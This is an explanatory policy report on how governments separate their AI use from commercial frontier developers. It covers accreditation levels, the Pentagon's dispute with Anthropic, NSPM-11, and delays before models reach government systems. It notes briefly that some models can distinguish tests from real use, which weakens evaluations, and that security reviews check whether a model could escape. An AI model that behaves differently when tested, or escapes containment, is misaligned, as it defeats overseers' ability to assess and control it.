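# Separating government AI from commercial frontier development, and what it does to governments' access to advanced capability

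## What would separating government AI from commercial AI mean?

Ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies use general-purpose AI to draft documents, search records, write software and analyse intelligence. The models come mostly from a handful of companies. For example, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the United States military runs commercial models on both its unclassified and its classified systems. Separating government AI from commercial AI means reducing the companies' control over the data, the machines, the model or the training of its successor. The extent of the separation can range from slight to substantial.

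The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. A model can drop out of the frontier without changing if a competitor releases a better one.

### How companies build and replace frontier models

AI models are developed in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that store the strength of the connections between its processing units. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of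 millions of dollars.

Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but doesn't specialise it for any task. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Adaptation applies the same techniques to an existing model, called the base model. For example, a hospital might train a base model further on radiological images, or an army might train one on its own intelligence reports.

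Inference means running a trained model to get answers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a preprint on the structure of the industry, treats training and inference as two kinds of spending. A developer pays for pre-training once per generation of models, whereas the cost of inference recurs with every question, and inference often runs on different chips. A state can therefore take over inference without being able to train a model. It still needs a lot of hardware, because current models work through many intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and each step uses computing power.

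The AI products people use contain more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters, web access and links to other software. A government that receives only a model's weights has to rebuild the rest of the system. Until it does, its staff will lack features that commercial users of the same model have.

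Companies replace their models every few months partly because they can put new post-training on an existing pre-trained model and release the result without paying for the whole process again. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from sheer size. Competition is the other reason. Asked about which company leads, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that "every month this industry changes — maybe every week."

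Michael was defending a change of suppliers, and his remark is an impression. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a model that a government froze for a year would manage tasks a little under a third as complex as the newest model could. A faster rate would leave it further behind.

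### What a government network requires

Before a government network may run a system, officials must review its security and formally approve it, a process called accreditation. In the Pentagon, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) handles this for cloud services, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out two steps. DISA first assesses the service and grants a provisional authorisation. Then the official responsible for a mission weighs the remaining risk to that mission's data and accepts it by issuing an "authority to operate".

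The authorisation covers a specific service, never a whole company. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, the approval applies to particular products, and military customers must use a set of controls called Assured Workloads and one of the higher tiers of support.

The strictness of the review depends on the cloud system's Impact Level, the Pentagon's rating of how sensitive the data on the system may be. DISA defines four levels.

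| Impact Level | Data | Who may share the cloud | Supplier's staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Publishable information and other low-sensitivity unclassified data | Anyone, including the public | No citizenship restriction |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Mainly US governments and their contractors, with strong virtual separation from any other customers | US citizens, nationals or other "US persons" |
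| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Federal government users, on machines physically separate from everyone else's | US citizens, nationals or other "US persons" |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal government users, on dedicated machines in facilities approved for classified work | US citizens with security clearance |

Pentagon announcements also refer to a level 7 for classified networks, but DISA's guide has no such level. The guide covers nothing above Secret, the middle of the three American classification grades according to DW, and leaves more sensitive missions to other rules.

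The biggest jump is to level 6, where the machines form a closed enclave that users can reach only over the military's secret network or other approved circuits. The supplier needs cleared premises and cleared employees, including top managers, and at least five of its people must have passed the most thorough type of background investigation. Many classified systems are also air-gapped, meaning they are physically cut off from the internet and from the supplier's own systems. A company can update its commercial service from its own offices at any time, but on an air-gapped network somebody has to bring the new version in and cleared people have to install it.

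The review continues after approval, under DISA rules that suit software that changes more slowly than frontier models do. A supplier must give 30 days' notice of any significant change, meaning one likely to affect the security state of the system. An independent assessor checks the system again after the change, and DISA can revoke the authorisation if the supplier makes a risky change without approval. Whether a new model counts as a significant change is open to argument, but if it does, the supplier must announce every replacement at least a month ahead. Some components take longer to clear, such as a supplier's service for managing encryption keys, which the National Security Agency takes at least three months to evaluate.

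### Five degrees of separation

The least separate arrangement is the public commercial service. An official uses the same chatbot as everyone else, on machines the supplier controls, and the supplier decides when to change the model. A press officer might use one to summarise a report the ministry has already published. At level 2, the Pentagon permits a service to be shared with the public if it has passed the federal government's common security review.

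In a government-only instance, the supplier runs the service only for government users. OpenAI announced one in February 2026 for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. It is a custom ChatGPT, so OpenAI still makes the model. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), it would run in authorised government cloud infrastructure for unclassified work, and the company would not use the data to train its public models.

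An air-gapped copy goes further and moves the supplier's model onto an isolated network. At the start of May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its level 6 and level 7 networks. The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes all eight as frontier AI companies, though NVIDIA is chiefly a chip maker and Oracle chiefly sells software and cloud capacity. The firm that owns the machines need not be the firm that made the model. Oracle, for example, told Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, that it offered ten cloud regions dedicated to the US government and its customers, and mentioned no models of its own. DISA expects the infrastructure at level 6 to be an exact or close copy of what the supplier sells commercially.

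With government-held weights, an agency keeps the model's weights on machines it controls and has the right to adapt them. It might download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, and train it further on its own case files. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, is a startup that makes open-source AI, according to DW. Grogan argues that holding the weights is the strongest position for a state, since no vendor can withdraw weights the government already has. This argument rests on how the arrangement is structured and has not yet been tested in practice.

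An air-gapped copy and government-held weights both sit on a government network, so they differ mainly in what rights the government has over the weights. A reported Pentagon plan falls near the boundary between the two. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that companies would train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, and company employees would see it only rarely and with clearance. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Ownership of the trained weights matters as much as ownership of the data, because if the company owns the weights, the government has a better air-gapped copy but little new independence.

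The last degree is a model the government trains itself, from pre-training onwards. A close example is Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, which trained it together, although public universities are not quite the same as a government.

The table gives the usual arrangement for each degree. A contract can alter any single cell.

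| Degree | Hardware | Weights | Updates | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public commercial service | Supplier or its cloud host | Supplier | Supplier, at any time | Supplier's standard terms |
| 2. Government-only instance | Supplier or its cloud host, in an accredited environment | Supplier | Supplier, subject to government review of significant changes | Negotiated contract |
| 3. Air-gapped copy | Government or a cleared cloud company | Copy on the government network; supplier keeps the rights | Supplier makes new versions; government decides when to admit them | Negotiated contract |
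| 4. Weights the government holds and adapts | Government or its contractor | Government holds a copy it may change | Government makes adaptations; a new base model comes from outside | Licence that came with the weights |
| 5. Model the government trains | Government, or rented machines | Government | Government | Government |

### Where the next model comes from

An air-gapped copy of a commercial model on government machines is almost completely separate in data and hardware. Analysts' questions never leave the network, the Pentagon owns its data, and DISA bars suppliers from using that data for anything outside the contract. But the copy's weights will be the same next year, when the supplier's commercial customers have moved on to a successor that the government has no means of producing.

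Holding the weights does little to change this. Adaptation improves a particular set of weights, so when a better base model appears, the agency has to obtain it and repeat the adaptation. Distillation is a cheaper way to build a capable model, by training a smaller "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". But the teacher has to exist first, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the method cannot directly advance the state of the art. The next model comes from the government only in the fifth row of the table, and even then the government must keep pace on its own.

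Michael told reporters that the Pentagon made a mistake in relying on one model, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. His remedy is to have several suppliers. According to Edwards, the department's stated aim in the May agreements is an architecture that avoids lock-in to any one vendor. This is a sensible protection against one company falling behind or leaving, but it doesn't help if the leading companies all raise their prices, tighten their conditions, or keep their best models for internal use.

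A developer's terms of use can also apply on air-gapped networks. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was already available on classified networks through third-party providers, but Anthropic still refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons control or domestic surveillance, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays Reuters. OpenAI, by contrast, lifted many of its usual restrictions for GenAI.mil, a less isolated system. A government's freedom to use a model therefore depends at least as much on the terms it negotiates with the developer as on the degree of separation.

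Some restrictions are built into the AI system rather than written into the contract. OpenAI describes safeguards in both the model and the platform around it. The model's safeguards come from training, so a government that receives the weights receives them too. A government can renegotiate a contract clause, but to change trained behaviour it needs the right to retrain the model and people who know how.

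### Acquiring, evaluating and understanding

The five degrees mostly describe the use of frontier models, but governments also want to acquire, evaluate and understand them. Acquiring a model means obtaining it on acceptable terms for as long as the work requires. Evaluating it means finding out what that particular model can do, where it fails and what harm it could cause. Understanding is broader and means knowing how such models are made, why they behave as they do and where the technology is heading.

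A government can have one of these without the others. An army may run a model on every classified network and know almost nothing about its training data. A testing body with pre-release access (permission to examine a model before the public can use it) may know a good deal about the dangers of a model that no ministry has bought.

A copy on a secure network helps with evaluation because officials can try the model on their own tasks, with secret data that they could never send to a company. They need to do this because results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". Some models can also now distinguish a test from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Test results apply only to the version tested, so officials must redo much of the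 work when the supplier replaces the model.

An understanding of how advanced models are made is harder for governments to buy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and least about internal models. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold this information. A government cannot recover it from a model's weights, which are the product of training and contain no record of the methods and failed attempts behind it. A state that trains its own model learns some of this first-hand, at whatever scale it can afford. But it needs contact with the companies to learn what they will do next, and the more completely it withdraws from their products, the fewer occasions it has for that contact.

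## Why do governments want independence from AI companies?

A government that relies on an AI company worries mainly that the company may forbid some of the work the government wants to do, and that it may change the model or stop supplying it. Both worries were at issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The dispute began in 2025 and was still before the courts in late November 2026. During the dispute, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which set out a general policy on how military and intelligence agencies should buy and control AI.

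### The contract and the two forbidden uses

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a legal analysis written for contractors. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the chronology that Anthropic later gave a court. By that account, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and in September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

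The Pentagon argued that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose. Trump later explained the principle behind this in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026): the military's legitimacy comes from an unbroken chain of accountability from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders. On this view, a supplier's terms of service should not restrict lawful military use, because the supplier is unelected.

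Under Secretary Emil Michael added a practical argument in a CNBC interview in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Weapons developers make up much of the department's supply chain, so a tool they are not allowed to use for their work is of little use to the department. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's chronology. He may have been describing the usage policy before Anthropic's concessions, or the two sides may read the same terms differently.

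Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up the last two limits because he feared that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. A promise to stay within the law would not have met this concern, because the law may permit surveillance that the company thinks is dangerous, and the government can change the rules after the company has signed.

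After talks broke down in the winter, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude's presence in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work.

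### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
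| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that a company enforcing its contract's limits in good faith was not an adversary bent on sabotage or subversion. She also found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk violated the company's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a copy of an American news report, quotes her finding that the government had no "articulable basis" for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model. In her view, officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them.

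The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic had acted without malice but considered its motives irrelevant under the 2018 act. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this training "manipulates" the product's design and operation. He wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the Pentagon believed its contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

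The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. The Pentagon had kept seeking Anthropic's business for years while the company campaigned for limits on AI, which suggested to the judges that the contract dispute had caused the break. Anthropic argued that the department could have ended the contract instead. The judges replied that an ordinary termination on the same security grounds would have hurt the company's reputation just as much. They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

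On the majority's reading, the 2018 act covers much ordinary commercial software. National Law Review gives the examples of a company able to cut off a customer for not paying and a developer able to send out updates. Judge Karen Henderson objected to this breadth in her dissent, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

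The majority's view describes dependence accurately, since whoever trains and updates a model controls what the customer's software will do. But every other AI developer has the same power as Anthropic, so when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it became dependent on the others.

The legal position may still change. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence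 work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### Removing Claude

Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in that war. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

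On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He also said that everything on the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". Maven, which the software company Palantir operates, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data.

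Contractors and former officials close to the work gave the BBC a different account. They said Claude was still in wide use around the end of September for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's copy of the BBC's report. Several said Claude was embedded in Maven. Both accounts could be partly right if the last 10% included some of the most important work, but Michael's statement about Maven is hard to reconcile with theirs.

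On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* includes the same statement. The removal took a little over seven months, missing the 180-day deadline by about five weeks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play".

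Six weeks later Michael was less categorical. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for war activities, supply-chain activities or "those things that they refuse to do". His answer does not rule out other uses, and it is hard to reconcile with the October statement.

Michael described the change of suppliers as a success. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own department's decision and offered no test results. A former senior official told the BBC that people inside the government had been concerned about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools.

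No public account describes Anthropic switching Claude off or degrading it during these months, even while it was suing the department, and the interruption came from the department itself. This weakens the dispute as evidence that companies will disable military systems, although Anthropic's restraint in one war doesn't guarantee that another supplier would behave the same way. The dispute is much stronger evidence that leaving a supplier is hard, because the Pentagon missed its deadline despite a direct order from its secretary and three large companies ready to take the work.

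### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, while the Pentagon was looking for replacements. The memorandum covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. Much of it concerns how they should obtain AI and how much power a supplier may keep over that AI.

Under section 2(a) of the memorandum, agencies must work closely with industry to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". Under section 2(b), they should first adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers. Where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may use a customised version or develop the technology internally, but no clause requires an agency to train its own frontier model. A supplier's refusal to allow some use might count as a mission limitation, but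 the memorandum doesn't define the phrase.

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, to disable or degrade it, or to make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. The word "capability" makes this rule demanding, because a contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a service, but the supplier of an ordinary cloud service can still do it. If agencies follow the text literally, they will have to put important systems on machines that the supplier can't reach.

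This rule also makes it harder to follow the order to provide the newest models without delay. Replacing a model is surely a material change, so each new release needs an official's approval. Agencies can comply with both only if they review models about as fast as the companies release them.

Section 4(a) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Trump's stated aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Section 4(f) adds joint exchanges for sharing data and models across separate secure networks, so that several agencies could use a model that one of them had adapted.

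**Secure computing.** Section 4(b) called for a plan, within 90 days, to give all national security bodies enough computing power. The plan should include advanced AI facilities built to high security standards and a range for testing AI on national security tasks. The facilities would let the government run large models without depending on a company's data centres. The test range, like the memorandum as a whole, depends on funding from Congress.

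Section 3(b) directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors, which matters because AI models often reach the military inside another firm's product, as Claude did inside Maven. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

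An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year when national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The permitted grounds include urgent operations, testing and evaluation, and sharing intelligence about threats, so a banned company could still give the government a model to test. By allowing these exceptions, the government implicitly accepts that it may need the products or knowledge of a company it has decided to punish.

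### What the deadlines produced

The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon had until then to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. Other officials had to deliver the computing plan, a policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex by the same date. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by late November, though it may have revised the policy without announcing it.

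The directive matters to the dispute over "all lawful uses" because a supplier that accepted this phrase in the summer of 2026 agreed to work under rules on autonomous weapons that the department had orders to rewrite. Crowell & Moring thought the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in war. A company can't know how much it has agreed to until the new text is public.

The procurement changes, the exchanges for data and models, and standard methods for testing AI were due by 3 October. Much of this work is internal or classified, so a lack of publicity would be weak evidence that agencies hadn't finished it.

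A new Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September, although reports of it mention no connection with NSPM-11. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, contracts must give the department enough rights over intellectual property and data to operate, maintain, modify and secure its software in the long term. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the instruction's rules for AI tools that help write software. Suppliers must guarantee by contract that they won't share government data and prompts or use them to train models outside the department, and must let officials audit the use of their services. Development teams must record which models and versions they used.

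### What a contract can secure

Contract clauses can deal with many of the risks in a system the government already uses. They can require the supplier to give notice of changes and wait for approval, protect the government's data, and give officials the right to inspect and modify the software. They can also let the department keep a particular version after the agreement ends. If that version is on an isolated network, the supplier has no practical way to shut it off, and the government can run it for as long as it has the machines and staff.

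A government that keeps a copy of an old model still has to decide what to do when a better one comes out. A contract could oblige the company to deliver every model it releases commercially during the next five years. The company then couldn't withhold any of its public models, but the contract wouldn't cover models kept for internal use or ensure that the company stayed at the frontier. A new model might also refuse tasks that the old one performed, because the company had trained it differently.

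A supplier's promise to deliver is also hard to enforce. If the supplier breaks it, the government can seek compensation or end the contract, but neither remedy gives it the model. Termination under NSPM-11 also cuts the agency off from the supplier's later models unless someone grants a waiver. The threat of lost business is weaker than it would be against a traditional arms maker. A $200 million contract is a small sum to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, nine months after the Pentagon moved to exclude it.

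Poland's purchase of Maven shows how easily a government can secure a system for now without securing its future updates or renewal. On 27 November 2026 the Polish defence ministry signed a five-year agreement with Palantir worth about $300 million. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, promised that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys". *This Week in Palantalk*, in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, points out that the location of the servers doesn't determine who updates the software, or what happens to Polish targeting work if the agreement lapses after five years. Kosiniak-Kamysz told critics that no European company could offer the same capabilities. If he is right, Poland will have little bargaining power when the agreement ends. American export controls can also stop a sale to a foreign buyer, even when the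 company wants to make it.

### What several suppliers can secure

Michael's preferred protection is having several suppliers, which is also the aim of the May 2026 agreements with eight companies. The migration gives this approach some support, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models good enough to test as substitutes, so the Pentagon could drop Claude without giving up frontier AI. A government with only one capable supplier would have had to accept that supplier's terms or go without.

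The real choice is narrower than eight companies, however, because some of them, such as NVIDIA and Oracle, are not mainly model developers. Several may also host or support the same model, which gives no protection if that model's developer withdraws. When the Pentagon needed to replace Claude on classified systems, the reported candidates came from three developers.

A department that signs an agreement with a second developer can't switch to its model immediately. Engineers have to connect the model to each system, officials have to accredit it, and users have to check that it performs their tasks well enough. Much of this work on replacements for Claude began after the order to remove it. To be able to switch quickly, a department would have to keep a second model connected and tested at all times, and repeat the work whenever either supplier released a new version. This costs more than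 relying on one supplier, but without it, switching takes months even with an agreement in place.

Competing companies may impose similar conditions. OpenAI published principles for its national security work in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's description of its Pentagon contracts, which bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two bans closely resemble the limits the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic, and the third goes beyond them.

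OpenAI's description doesn't explain why the department accepted these terms. The contracts may define the forbidden uses more narrowly, or give the government the final word on whether a use is allowed. OpenAI is also more deferential in public, saying that companies' role is to help inform such decisions and "not make them alone". Still, the department replaced a supplier that had two restrictions with one that publicly claims three. If OpenAI trains similar restrictions into its models, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would let the department exclude it on the same grounds. Having several suppliers helps when one company's terms are unusual, but not when most leading developers object to the same uses.

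Substitution also fails when one company has a capability that the others lack. In May 2026, two months after the designation, Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model as "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair weaknesses in software. He said the government was handling it as a matter for all agencies. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees kept using Anthropic's tools, including the Mythos models, throughout the controversy. A department in this position can make an exception for the company it has excluded, or wait until a competitor catches up.

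## How far behind do government AI systems run?

NSPM-11 ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models "without delay". In the 2026 cases with public dates, the lag between a model's commercial release and its arrival on a government system ranged from one day to about six months. Agencies got new models fastest where a supplier could add them to a service that officials had already approved, and slowest where OpenAI and the Pentagon had to set up a new one.

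These dates come from company announcements and the trade press. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, complains that the United States doesn't measure how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which builds planning software for military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in easier access.

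### How ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil

More than 3 million people are entitled to use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the first product, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). ChatGPT's route to the platform is the best-documented example of the steps a company's product goes through to reach government users.

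OpenAI's programme for federal customers began in June 2025 with a CDAO contract, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On 9 February 2026 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. The announcement gave no delivery date, as Harper (2026) noted in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*. Eight months passed between the contract and the announcement, but GenAI.mil didn't open until six months into that period, so not all of it should count as delay.

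Engineers then had to build a version of ChatGPT separate from the commercial one, because staff would use it for controlled unclassified information. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who worked on such preparations and called them "arduous". The team has to find computing power, track users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out.

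In June, Mohammed Husain of OpenAI told a conference that he expected to announce the launch of ChatGPT Mil in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). The service went live on 31 August with accreditation at Impact Level 5. That was 203 days after the February announcement and about eight weeks after Husain's date. Press reports of the launch give no reason for the delay, and nobody has published how much of the 203 days went to engineering and how much to security review.

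The Pentagon had promised xAI's Grok for "early 2026", but it also arrived on 31 August. That two suppliers reached the platform late and on the same day suggests the government caused at least some of the delay, although each company may have had its own problems.

Rollout to users was much quicker. GenAI.mil had already attracted more than 1.7 million people by the end of August, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). They could find the new chatbot on a site they already knew. It also helped that the Navy had told its commands in January to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April.

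Teaching people to use the tools takes longer. Soon after the platform opened, an Air Force leader told DefenseScoop that he wouldn't use it until someone specified how and for which work. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that 50,000 people had signed up for training by June 2026, about 3% of the number who had used the platform by August. Navy rules forbid staff from entering personally identifiable or health information, so a personnel office can't use the chatbot for much of its work, however new the model is.

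### Which version went live

DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said that ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's new chatbot, opened with GPT-5.4 and that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon". OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 commercially in early March, during the controversy over its Pentagon contract mentioned in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. The model was therefore about six months old when ChatGPT Mil opened.

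This version lag is similar in length to the 203-day onboarding delay but measures something different. The onboarding delay is the time it took to get a new supplier onto the platform, and the Pentagon shouldn't have to repeat most of that work. The version lag is the model's age on the day staff could first use it, and it can grow or shrink with every update. GPT-5.4 wasn't yet on the market when the Pentagon announced the partnership, so OpenAI must have settled on it during preparations. If the two sides had fixed the version on 9 February, the model would have been more than 203 days old at launch.

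Commercial customers had been using the GPT-5.6 series, which consists of Sol, Terra and Luna, for 53 days by then. DefenseScoop's source described Terra as OpenAI's most advanced model, but Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) describes Sol that way. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could already use Sol in July, so they had a stronger OpenAI model than the one GenAI.mil offered military staff at the end of August.

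Even if the Pentagon had upgraded promptly to GPT-5.6, it would soon have fallen behind commercial users. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 in its commercial chat service on 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra in its tools for office work and programming on 26 October, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

### Other documented cases

The table lists the cases with at least one public date. FedRAMP is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, the common security review for cloud services that federal agencies buy. Its Moderate level covers controlled unclassified information.

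| Model | Commercial release | Government availability | Network | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Microsoft's air-gapped Secret and Top Secret clouds | 35 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026 | GenAI.mil, level 5 | 8 weeks, by Google's count |
| GPT-5.4 | Early March 2026 | Early June 2026 | Amazon's government cloud | About 3 months |
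| GPT-5.4 | Early March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | GenAI.mil, level 5 | About 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 series | 9 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise, FedRAMP Moderate | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 series, for HHS staff | 9 July 2026 | Late July 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise, FedRAMP Moderate | 2 to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July 2026 | Promised "soon" on 31 August 2026 | GenAI.mil, level 5 | More than 53 days |
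| Grok for Government | Version not public | 31 August 2026 | GenAI.mil, level 5 | Unknown |

The only classified case has one of the shorter lags, at 35 days, even though classified networks are the most isolated. Microsoft says in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) that customer requests for faster access influenced an accelerated release. Microsoft was also adding a model to classified clouds it already ran, whereas ChatGPT Mil was a new service. Analysts may have waited longer than 35 days, because each mission still needs its own authority to operate.

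OpenAI could serve federal customers the day after release because a FedRAMP authorisation covers the cloud service, and the company had held one for ChatGPT Enterprise since April. But HHS staff waited until late July for models that other federal customers could use on the 10th. Nextgov/FCW doesn't explain the difference.

Google's case shows how long a routine update can take on a military platform. Gemini 3.1 Pro took eight weeks to reach GenAI.mil, and none of that time was spent finding a new supplier, because Gemini had been on the platform since December. For several of those weeks the model was in preview and some users could already try it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

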